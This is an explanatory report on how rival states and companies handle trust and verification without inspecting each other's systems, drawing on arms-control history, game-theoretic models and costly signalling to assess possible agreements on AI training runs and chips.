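# Trust and verification between technology rivals that cannot inspect each other's systems

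## Trust, reliance and verification defined

This report examines how rival states and companies handle trust and verification when neither side can inspect the other's systems. A government may need to know how far a rival's weapons or computers have advanced, or a company may need to know whether a foreign component has a hidden weakness. The rival knows the answer but usually has good reason to keep it secret. Most of the experience with this problem comes from arms control, where governments spent decades working out what to declare, what to let inspectors see and how much uncertainty to accept. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) software and the chips that run it.

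### An agreement to declare training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of compute, but neither will open its laboratories to the other. Developers make a model by training it, which means using chips to process an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the processing capacity this takes, and the agreement would set its threshold as a number of calculations. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, an industrial building with extensive power, cooling and network cabling.

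Compute is a natural thing to declare because chips are physical objects that a government can find, count and withhold. Data and algorithms are harder to track because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out, they copy easily. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

No such agreement exists. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) analysed a version in which laboratories and data-centre operators keep tamper-evident records and a joint secretariat compares those records with counts of chips. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other is building, without limiting what either builds. Daley concedes that this appeals only to parties who value warning. A leader who expects a short lead to become permanent has little reason to join.

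The two governments have agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how that would work.

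Under the imagined agreement, the difficulty would be interpreting a lack of declarations. If China declared nothing for six months, American officials would have to decide whether it had carried out no huge training runs or had hidden one, and Chinese officials would face the same question about the United States. The declarations themselves would cause little trouble, since few governments would gain by announcing a huge training run that was not happening.

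### Trust and mere reliance

One way to settle that question is to trust the other side. Philosophers use the word more narrowly than most people do. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, relying on the new security guard to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. On this account, trust means relying on another's good will, and its failure can be a betrayal rather than just a disappointment. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them if he had slept in one day.

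It is awkward to look for good will between Washington and Beijing, and Katherine Hawley's account of trust, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is based on commitment instead. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on the colleague. If we have planned to eat together and the colleague brings nothing, I have grounds to feel betrayed, because the colleague made a commitment. For Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

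This fits treaties rather well. Before the agreement, an unannounced Chinese training run might alarm American officials, but it wouldn't break a promise. The same run a day after the agreement took effect would be a breach.

Philosophers disagree about whether a state or a company can be an object of trust at all. Karen Jones counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Hawley was sceptical, arguing that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that an account based on commitments can extend it to them. For this report, the way governments treat each other seems reason enough to count them as objects of trust. They sign undertakings in their own name and accuse one another of a breach when an undertaking is broken, which goes beyond mere reliance.

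Scholars of international relations define trust differently. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd treats it as a belief about what the other side wants. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes his definitions of trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" and mistrust as the belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Such beliefs can be stronger or weaker, so one can ask how much trust a cautious state needs.

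A stripped-down calculation shows the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the other side will keep the agreement, *g* what one gains if it does, and *l* what one loses if it cheats, both measured against having no agreement. Joining pays when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which rearranges to

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If cheating by the other side would harm a state four times as much as honest cooperation would benefit it, the state should join only if it is more than 80% confident that the other side will be honest. If verification catches cheating early enough to reduce the harm to the size of the benefit, the threshold falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, but in general a state needs less trust to cooperate when a betrayal would do less harm.

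If a rival keeps its word only because it fears getting caught, Baier and Kydd would not call counting on that fear trust, but Hawley would allow that it can be, since motives do not matter as long as there is a commitment and one relies on it. Hawley's version is easier to apply between rivals because their motives are hidden, though it needs Baier's point that trusting leaves one open to injury. Trust here therefore means willingness to be exposed to harm by another party because one expects it to honour an obligation. Reliance means acting on the expectation that a party or system will behave in a certain way, whatever its motives.

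A buyer may run its business on a rival country's chip because no other chip will do the job. This exposes the buyer to harm, since the chip might contain a backdoor, a hidden way in for its maker or its maker's government. But the buyer accepts the exposure because it has no alternative, which is not the reason that the definition of trust requires. Like the customer in the poisoned shop, it counts on the seller wanting revenue and knowing that a discovered backdoor would ruin sales.

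One can also rely on a party for one thing and distrust it over another. Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. The buyer can rely on the chip to do arithmetic but distrust the maker's promise that it has no backdoor, and so keep its most sensitive work off the machine.

### Monitoring and verification

A party that does not want to trust a rival can try to check what the rival is doing. Arms control has useful terms for this, although people use them loosely. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's essay on who decides whether a state has broken a treaty, separates monitoring, the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, from verification, a judgement "made at the political level" on whether a party is complying. Metering a data centre's power use is monitoring, while concluding that the power went into an undeclared training run is verification.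 Two governments can accept the same meter readings and still disagree about that conclusion. Inspectors under the main American–Russian arms treaties have been limited to monitoring, since they could report an "ambiguity" but had no authority to declare a "violation".

In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of sixteen government experts used a wider definition, which includes collecting and analysing information if the purpose is to judge compliance. The panel included American, Chinese and Russian officials and agreed on the text by consensus, so the definition has some standing with the parties that matter most here. The panel also left the final assessment to states, even when an international body carries out the inspections. Both definitions centre on judgement, and verification is best understood as gathering evidence and judging from it whether a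 party's claim is true or its commitment is kept, while monitoring is only the gathering.

In computer security, the party that makes a claim is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies these terms to governments and private institutions, and allows a third party to act as verifier. It also separates verification from enforcement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, which decide how to respond.

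In the training-run agreement, each government is both a prover and a verifier. The United States has to show China that its own declarations are true, and it has to verify China's. It also has to check its own companies, because it cannot declare a run it doesn't know about. The UN panel observed that some states have serious problems monitoring private bodies on their own territory.

### What a rival can do, is doing and intends

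If American analysts have a good count of the chips in a Chinese data centre, they have learned something about the rival's capability (what it could do), but not its conduct (what it is doing) or its intentions (what it means to do later). People often confuse the three. Ifft's example is the statement that a country has the "capability" to make biological weapons, which is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry but sounds like an accusation.

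With AI, even inferring capability from chips is unreliable. Daley calls compute a warning indicator and cautions against equating it with capability. A better algorithm can get more out of the same number of calculations, so a training run below the threshold can produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Some models also gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. China could therefore declare every run it was required to and still have capabilities that no one else expected.

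Conduct is also a poor guide to intention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft explains that its negotiators left this gap because a state digging a test shaft might be planning to cheat, but might also want to be ready in case the treaty collapses and it has to withdraw. An undeclared training run would be just as hard to interpret, since a company could have miscounted its chips or a ministry could have misunderstood the rule. For this reason, the UN panel treats inadvertent breaches separately from deliberate ones and prescribes advice and help for the inadvertent ones.

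Peaceful intentions are also weak evidence about capability. The same cluster of chips can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a government that sincerely means to use it for medicine will still own it if its intentions change. Ifft says Iran's intentions would remain central to any solution on its nuclear programme even if everyone agreed on all the facts. The training-run agreement covers only one kind of conduct, so a state has to judge intentions from other evidence, chiefly costly signals, which are acts that would require too great a sacrifice from a party with worse intentions.

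### Who holds the secret and who bears the risk

Between two states, as in the training-run case, each government holds secrets about its own laboratories and risks being cheated by the other. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states fear openness will let others find and exploit weak points in their industrial or military systems. This is the transparency-security trade-off, and it is hardest for the side with more to hide.

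Two AI developers would face a commercial version of this problem if they promised each other to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Each guards the methods that give it an edge, and each stands to lose customers to a competitor that quietly skips the tests. But part of the risk falls on others. Harack notes that an AI disaster could jeopardize a company's future no matter who caused it, and the public would bear the damage without having been party to the promise.

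Once a state allows a controlled product to be exported, only the foreign buyer knows where it is and what it is doing. The exporting state bears the risk that its chips, for example, end up in a rival's weapons programme. As early as 2007, the UN panel pointed to authenticated end-use certificates, which record who will use a product and for what, as a way to help monitor such transfers.

A state that depends on a foreign supplier is in the opposite position. The supplier knows the design, and the state bears the risk of spying, sabotage or a sudden end to updates. Harack suggests that such states would want to buy AI services that provably cannot retain a customer's data.

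One shipment of chips can create both of these last relationships. The exporting government wants to know what the buyer is doing with the chips, and the buyer's government wants to know what the maker has put inside them. A device that reports a chip's location would reassure the exporter but alarm the importer, because it looks a lot like a backdoor to the importer.

### "Trust, but verify"

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In his *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Reagan quoted the Russian maxim "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. Reagan then called the treaty's verification regime the most stringent in history, with each country's inspectors living on the other's territory.

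Taken literally, the two parts of the maxim conflict. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car has stopped trusting the friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Baier's third place, what the other party is trusted with, resolves the conflict. A government can check what it will not take on trust, such as the number of missiles, and still trust the other side with something else. Under the 1987 treaty, each government agreed to admit resident inspectors from its chief enemy, which meant trusting them not to use the posting for espionage, or at least accepting the risk that they would.

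Complete verification would, in principle, make trust unnecessary for a single obligation. In the calculation above, if checking reduced the loss from cheating to nothing, the confidence a state needs would also fall to nothing. But checking is never that complete. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in the preface to a 1985 book on verification that "total certainty is unobtainable." In practice, Ifft notes, inspectors who find nothing may have gone to the wrong site, gone to the right site at the wrong time, or spoken to the wrong people.

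Checking also requires trust in the tools used, including the meter's hardware and software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that rivals would have to audit both together to be confident that neither contained a secret backdoor. Harack has a similar worry about confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets agreed code run on private data without exposing it. Industry designed it for commerce, and Harack is not confident it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

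Verification also requires trust in the examiners. Baier remarks that even people who cooperate under coercion have to trust the overseer with the whip to do his part. In Daley's scheme, an expert panel tests the monitoring methods, but the tests will not reassure the two governments if they doubt that the panel will protect their information or describe its results accurately. A state could appoint a second panel to watch the first, but it would then have to trust that panel too.

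Verification cannot establish what a state will do in the future. Ifft describes a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would let a state run a legal, peaceful programme, get close to a weapon under inspection, then withdraw and finish building it. Every inspection along the way might have been accurate. Training runs pose a similar problem because the model remains after the run ends. China or the United States could declare a run, let monitors confirm its size, and put the finished model to some unwelcome use years later. Daley observes that a check provides information but no warning if it uncovers an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

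## Why a party with nothing to hide may refuse inspection

A state that is keeping an agreement may still refuse to let its rival check, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to explain why states refuse to open their territory to inspection even though arms races cost them so much. The more familiar explanation for arms races is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could cure that fear by opening its territory, because a rival with enough access would see any cheating at once and could respond to it.

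### A deal without inspections

In the model, state B can arm in secret. In each period, state A either takes some costly action against B, such as a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a division of whatever they are disputing. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in new arms. If the investment fails, B can try again. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately and has to offer B better terms from then on.

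Without a deal, B arms, and A either puts up with it or fights. Either way they waste something, so both could gain from a bargain in which A offers better terms and B stops arming. If A catches B cheating, the better terms end. When A relies only on its own spies and satellites, such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
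| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has failed so far | unknown |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| W | Value to B of a conflict once it has the new arms | 10 |
| V | Value to B of what follows if A catches and punishes it | 5 |
| S | Surplus, the value that a deal saves for the two sides together | 1 |

In this invented example, the disputed issues are worth 1 per period, or 1/(1 − δ) = 20 over the whole future. Without a deal, A gets 14, B gets 5, and conflict destroys the remaining 1, which is the surplus a deal would save.

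The right-hand side of the condition is B's temptation to arm. B gives up 0.1 for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 5 in the next period, which is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.375. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose. B forfeits its reward if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A detects it. This loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which equals the temptation when τ is about 0.33. A therefore needs roughly a one-in-three chance of catching B in each period.

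That is well short of certainty, but if B's investment were twice as likely to succeed, with everything else unchanged, A would need a detection chance of about 87%. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a state that is good at nuclear engineering to need closer monitoring than a beginner. They also expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter less.

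### A deal with inspections

If A cannot see enough by itself, B can let it see more by admitting inspectors. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also recruit informers, pick out targets or discover how weak B's other forces are. Any of these would improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

The deal now has to meet two conditions. One is the condition above, with the higher detection chance that inspectors provide and with S and V adjusted for the possibility that A attacks while B is open. The other is

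1 + δO − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where O is the value to A of a conflict while B is open, and V is still B's value when it is closed and has no deal. The left-hand side adds up what each side could get by walking away. A could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and B could expel them and start arming. The 1 stands for the current period, which the two sides have already divided by the time B can cheat. If these alternatives add up to more than the total available, no division will satisfy both sides.

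In the example, the condition holds only if O is at most about 14.6. A's conflict value was 14 before inspection, so if the inspectors' access raises it by more than about 4%, no deal is possible, even when B has no wish to cheat.

Suppose that A's spies and satellites give it a 10% chance of detecting cheating, and that every ten percentage points added by inspectors shift 0.1 of conflict value from B to A. Any detection chance between about 36% and 70% would then support a deal. If every ten points shifted 0.3 instead, A would need at least a 44% chance of detection to deter cheating, but above 30% it would rather attack than keep its word, so no inspection scheme could work.

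Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did not shift the balance of power, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slowly A could respond to B's arming. The obstacle is that A cannot commit to not using what it learns.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that when there is no deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A is already certain that B is arming. B refuses because opening up would weaken it in a conflict, not because it needs to conceal its arming, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm, as in the imagined US–China agreement on training runs, and the main results hold.

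### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, and American intelligence could not tell that they had stopped. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war, and outsiders learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

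To be convincing, inspections in Iraq would have had to cover the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job included concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

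Coe and Vaynman base their account of Iraq's motives on research by Gregory Koblentz, who drew on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. In the recordings, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site tied to Saddam's security.

This is good evidence that Iraq feared the inspectors for reasons other than hidden weapons. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which fits poorly with the model, because in it both sides fully know how much harm inspection would do. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with his disarmament.

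Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription made it easy to expand an army quickly. Inspectors could have dealt with these problems, as Allied supervisors had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles.

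Britain would not accept such supervision for itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty thought them tolerable only while other countries did not know about this "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called it. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown France how little that promise was worth. The United States similarly worried that Japan would discover the state of American defences in the Philippines.

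Both superpowers recognised the problem early in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellites, which had become good enough for checking compliance.

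The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. In the later talks, it proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

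This is the most persuasive case because the same two governments negotiated twice over the same missiles and succeeded after finding a safer way to inspect. But Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, which changed far more than the inspection terms.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

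### Where AI falls on two scales

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses develop along the same path, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

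The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, each inspection reveals more about other weapons and industries.

A problem with one property is often manageable. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But the technology is separate from most other activity, and an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Coe and Vaynman find the same logic in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Warships have the opposite combination. Navies and shipyards are widespread, but a battleship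 does not look like a cargo vessel, so rivals can monitor warships from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found almost no arms control agreements in this zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system.

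Their best evidence comes from space, because the technology changed. In the 1960s there were few satellites, and military ones were fairly easy to recognise, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

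The same idea offers another explanation for SALT I. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on large open launch pads. American analysts could therefore tell the two apart more easily, even without better satellites. Since satellites also improved at about the same time, it is hard to say which change mattered more.

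For AI, the two scales give different answers depending on what an agreement would limit.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy | Low | Satellites can do most of the checking |
| Biotechnology | Hard, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | High | Inspectors need close access, which exposes trade secrets |
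| AI data centres | Easy to find, but hard to tell what they are computing | High | Rivals can count buildings from outside but need access to check their use |
| AI software in weapons | Hard, since any difference lies in the code | High | Dead zone |

The entry for data centres follows Daley, who places large computing clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The monitor could also learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the security services.

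Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI in general, but their data do not really test that view. They left out technologies that only serve as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, or improve how weapons perform. A limit on AI chips or training runs is outside the cases they studied, so applying their theory to it is an extrapolation.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One scheme would install hardware in data centres solely for verification. If that hardware reported only whether a site had complied, it would ease the trade-off much as the missile sensor did in 1987. Large sites may also stay easy to find, since the computing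 power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

None of this would help much with AI software inside weapons. Vaynman and Volpe propose a way around that problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Leading states and companies would form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join for access to government contracts and lucrative markets. The plan would raise distinguishability only for systems whose owners follow the rules, since a state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off.

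### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on who controls them and what else they can detect.

Verification is generally easier to accept when the sensors work from outside a country's borders. Small commercial satellites let states see more without asking permission. A state's adversaries would be watching from orbit with or without an agreement, so an agreement that relies on these satellites doesn't expose the state any further.

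A state asked to consent to a sensor needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning limits on what the sensor collects and proof that the limits are working. The state can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but it cannot stop the inspector looking around or check afterwards what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution and line of sight is much safer for the state. Older equipment may be preferable to the latest model, because both sides understand what it can do.

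Drones are useful for inspection because they are precise, flexible and able to linger over a site. But a drone that can change course in flight can also stray towards something it was not supposed to see, so even a state that is complying with an agreement may refuse to allow it. The monitoring state could prove that its drone will stay on the agreed path by revealing how the control software works, but that would expose its own secrets.

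Technology also affects concealment. If a state can hide violations more effectively, its rival must demand more access, which makes a deal harder to reach. If it can hide secrets unrelated to the deal, it can let inspectors in at less risk. Most methods of concealment would probably serve both purposes, so Vaynman finds the overall effect difficult to predict.

Vaynman judges that small satellites make agreements more likely and that AI makes them less likely. AI can search far more imagery than human analysts can, but it also makes it harder for the inspected state to know what it is revealing, because a detail that looks harmless may become informative when an AI system combines it with many others. In 2021, she also gave weight to the unreliability of AI, citing image classifiers that a few stickers could fool. That point has probably held up less well than her concern about espionage.

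Daley applies that concern to the monitoring of AI itself. Even brief reports confirming only that a data centre has kept to the rules could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with power readings, hiring records and satellite images, or store them until it has a better system to analyse them. States that fear this will release less information. Their rivals will then be less certain about compliance and will ask for more access, which makes that fear worse.

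Daley proposes designing monitoring systems so that the inspected party can check what information they collect, keep and pass on. He admits that nobody knows whether this design would withstand a determined state. It also would not limit what an intelligence agency could infer by combining the reports with other information.

### Political upheaval as an opening

The 2019 model implies that, with enough monitoring, what a rival wants does not matter. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) keeps the trade-off but gives beliefs about the rival a much larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states, and asks why some allow intrusive inspections while others rely on self-reporting.

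Vaynman argues that states agree to monitoring when they become uncertain about a rival, particularly because of political upheaval inside it. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival has strong reasons to cheat. It does not sign, because monitoring would cost money and expose secrets for a deal that would probably fail. If a change of leadership brings that estimate closer to 50%, a deal with heavy monitoring may be worth the risk. Vaynman calls this path risking. In the other path, hedging, two states with good relations have restrained themselves informally but become less sure of each other, so they put their arrangement in writing and add some light reporting.

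Vaynman's opening example of a deal reached amid doubts about the other side's intentions is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections meant for Reagan's policy. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran deal.

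The earlier article attributes the missile treaty's success to inspections becoming safer, while the book attributes it to each side becoming less certain that the other was hostile. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that is less sure of its rival's hostility has more reason to look for a safer way to inspect. But the article suggests that negotiators hoping for an agreement should wait for better inspection methods, while the book suggests that they should watch for political change.

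### Rivals who would rather win

All of this assumes that both sides would gain from an agreement they could verify. A state that expects to win the race may see no gain in one.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. The paper also objects to treating AI as a type of weapon that states can count and cap, and instead describes a contest between industrial economies over computing power, chip factories and skilled people.

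Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it. He doubts that today's great powers are, partly because they haven't been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis that showed them how much harm a failure to agree might do. Each also worries that if it seems eager, the other will demand political concessions.

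Coe and Vaynman have a partial answer. They say that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible. Wanting to win is therefore not enough to rule out a deal, because if both sides can foresee which of them will win the race, they could agree on terms that reflect that outcome and save themselves the expense.

The answer depends on the race being wasteful, which is less clear for AI than it was for missiles. A data centre that trains a military model can also train commercial ones, whereas a missile in a silo earns nothing, so slowing down in AI would mean giving up useful products as well as weapons. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not cover limits that harm the civilian economy. Their example is a ban on all motor vehicles between the wars, which would have been fairly easy to verify but might have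 done too much economic harm to be worthwhile.

This would reduce the surplus S in the earlier formula. If S fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the required chance of detection would rise from 33% to about 77%. If S fell to zero, the left-hand side would be zero whatever the value of τ, and even perfect monitoring could not produce a deal. The objection is therefore correct whenever there is nothing to gain from restraint. The model cannot be used to determine whether that is true of AI, because it takes the surplus as given. Vaynman's book also assumes that states can gain from cooperation and leaves it to others to argue about whether they do.

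The objection is strongest against caps. The imagined agreement on training runs sets none, so its surplus would have to come from fewer surprises. Whether that is worth much depends on what makes the race dangerous. In the 2025 collection, Kreps argues that the main danger is uncertainty about how far a rival has got. If so, even two governments determined to race would benefit from declarations. Brundage argues in the same volume that the danger is the speed itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to keep up. Declarations would do little about that, and might make it worse if each one pushed the other side to go faster.

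## Promises and costly signals of intention

If a government asks its rival whether it wants restraint or wants to win, the rival will say it wants restraint, even if it plans to cheat. A promise that both an honest rival and a cheating one would make doesn't help the government tell which it faces. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by making them and the listener can neither enforce nor check them. An act is more informative if a rival with worse intentions would have lost too much by taking it.

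### A worked example

Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative. The rival can show restraint by scrapping a weapons programme in plain view. A cooperative rival never much wanted the weapon, so it would lose 3 by scrapping it and gain 5 from the better relations that follow. An exploitative rival had plans for the weapon, so it would lose 8. It would gain 6 from being trusted, slightly more than the cooperative rival, because it can take advantage of the trust.

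The cooperative rival makes a net gain of 2 by scrapping the programme, while the exploitative rival would make a net loss of 2 and so keeps it. A state that sees its rival scrap the programme can therefore raise its confidence that the rival is cooperative from 50% to near certainty, above the 80% a state needed before signing an agreement in the first section's example.

If the exploitative rival loses only 4 instead of 8 by scrapping its programme, perhaps because it has a second one hidden elsewhere, it also comes out 2 ahead. Both kinds of rival then scrap the programme, so the state sees the same act as before but is still only 50% confident.

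| What the rival does | Net gain if cooperative | Net gain if exploitative | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a bare promise | 5 − 0 = 5 | 6 − 0 = 6 | Nothing |
| Scraps a programme an exploiter needs | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | Which kind of rival it faces |
| Scraps a programme an exploiter can spare | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Nothing |
| Spends 4 on a lavish summit | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Nothing |

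The summit shows that a sacrifice alone does not reassure anyone. An exploitative rival gains more from being trusted than a cooperative one does, so it will make any sacrifice that a cooperative rival would. To be reassuring, an act has to require a greater sacrifice from a rival that means harm than from one that does not.

The rewards in the table are assumed, but a state has no reason to reward either kind of rival if it knows that both would scrap the programme. In one stable outcome, the cooperative rival always scraps the programme, the exploitative one does so a quarter of the time, and the state responds warmly in two cases out of three. Seeing the programme scrapped then raises the state's confidence that its rival is cooperative from 50% to 80%, which just reaches the threshold for a warm response. An imperfect signal can therefore still be useful, provided that imitating it is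 unattractive enough to deter most exploitative rivals.

### Costs now and costs later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state can sink costs by incurring them now, whatever happens next, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to incur costs only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning.

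Fearon was writing about threats. A state that cares a great deal about a dispute will spend more to win it than one that is bluffing, so spending alone can show that a threat is serious. Reassurance is harder, for the reason the summit illustrates.

Tying one's hands works only if someone is likely to notice a breach, though it looks like the better way to reassure because an honest state never suffers the penalty. If an exploitative rival gains 6 from being trusted and would lose 12 if exposed, the risk deters it from making a false public promise only when the chance of exposure is above one half. The chance may well be that high for a missile silo that satellites can photograph. It is probably much lower for software inside a weapon, unless an insider talks, so a promise about that software does little to tie a state's hands.

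In Kydd's account of reassurance between states, a cooperative state wins trust with gestures small enough to risk before it knows what the other side wants, but large enough that an exploitative state would refuse to make them. The gestures must be this large because an exploitative state may give up something minor to set up a bigger betrayal later.

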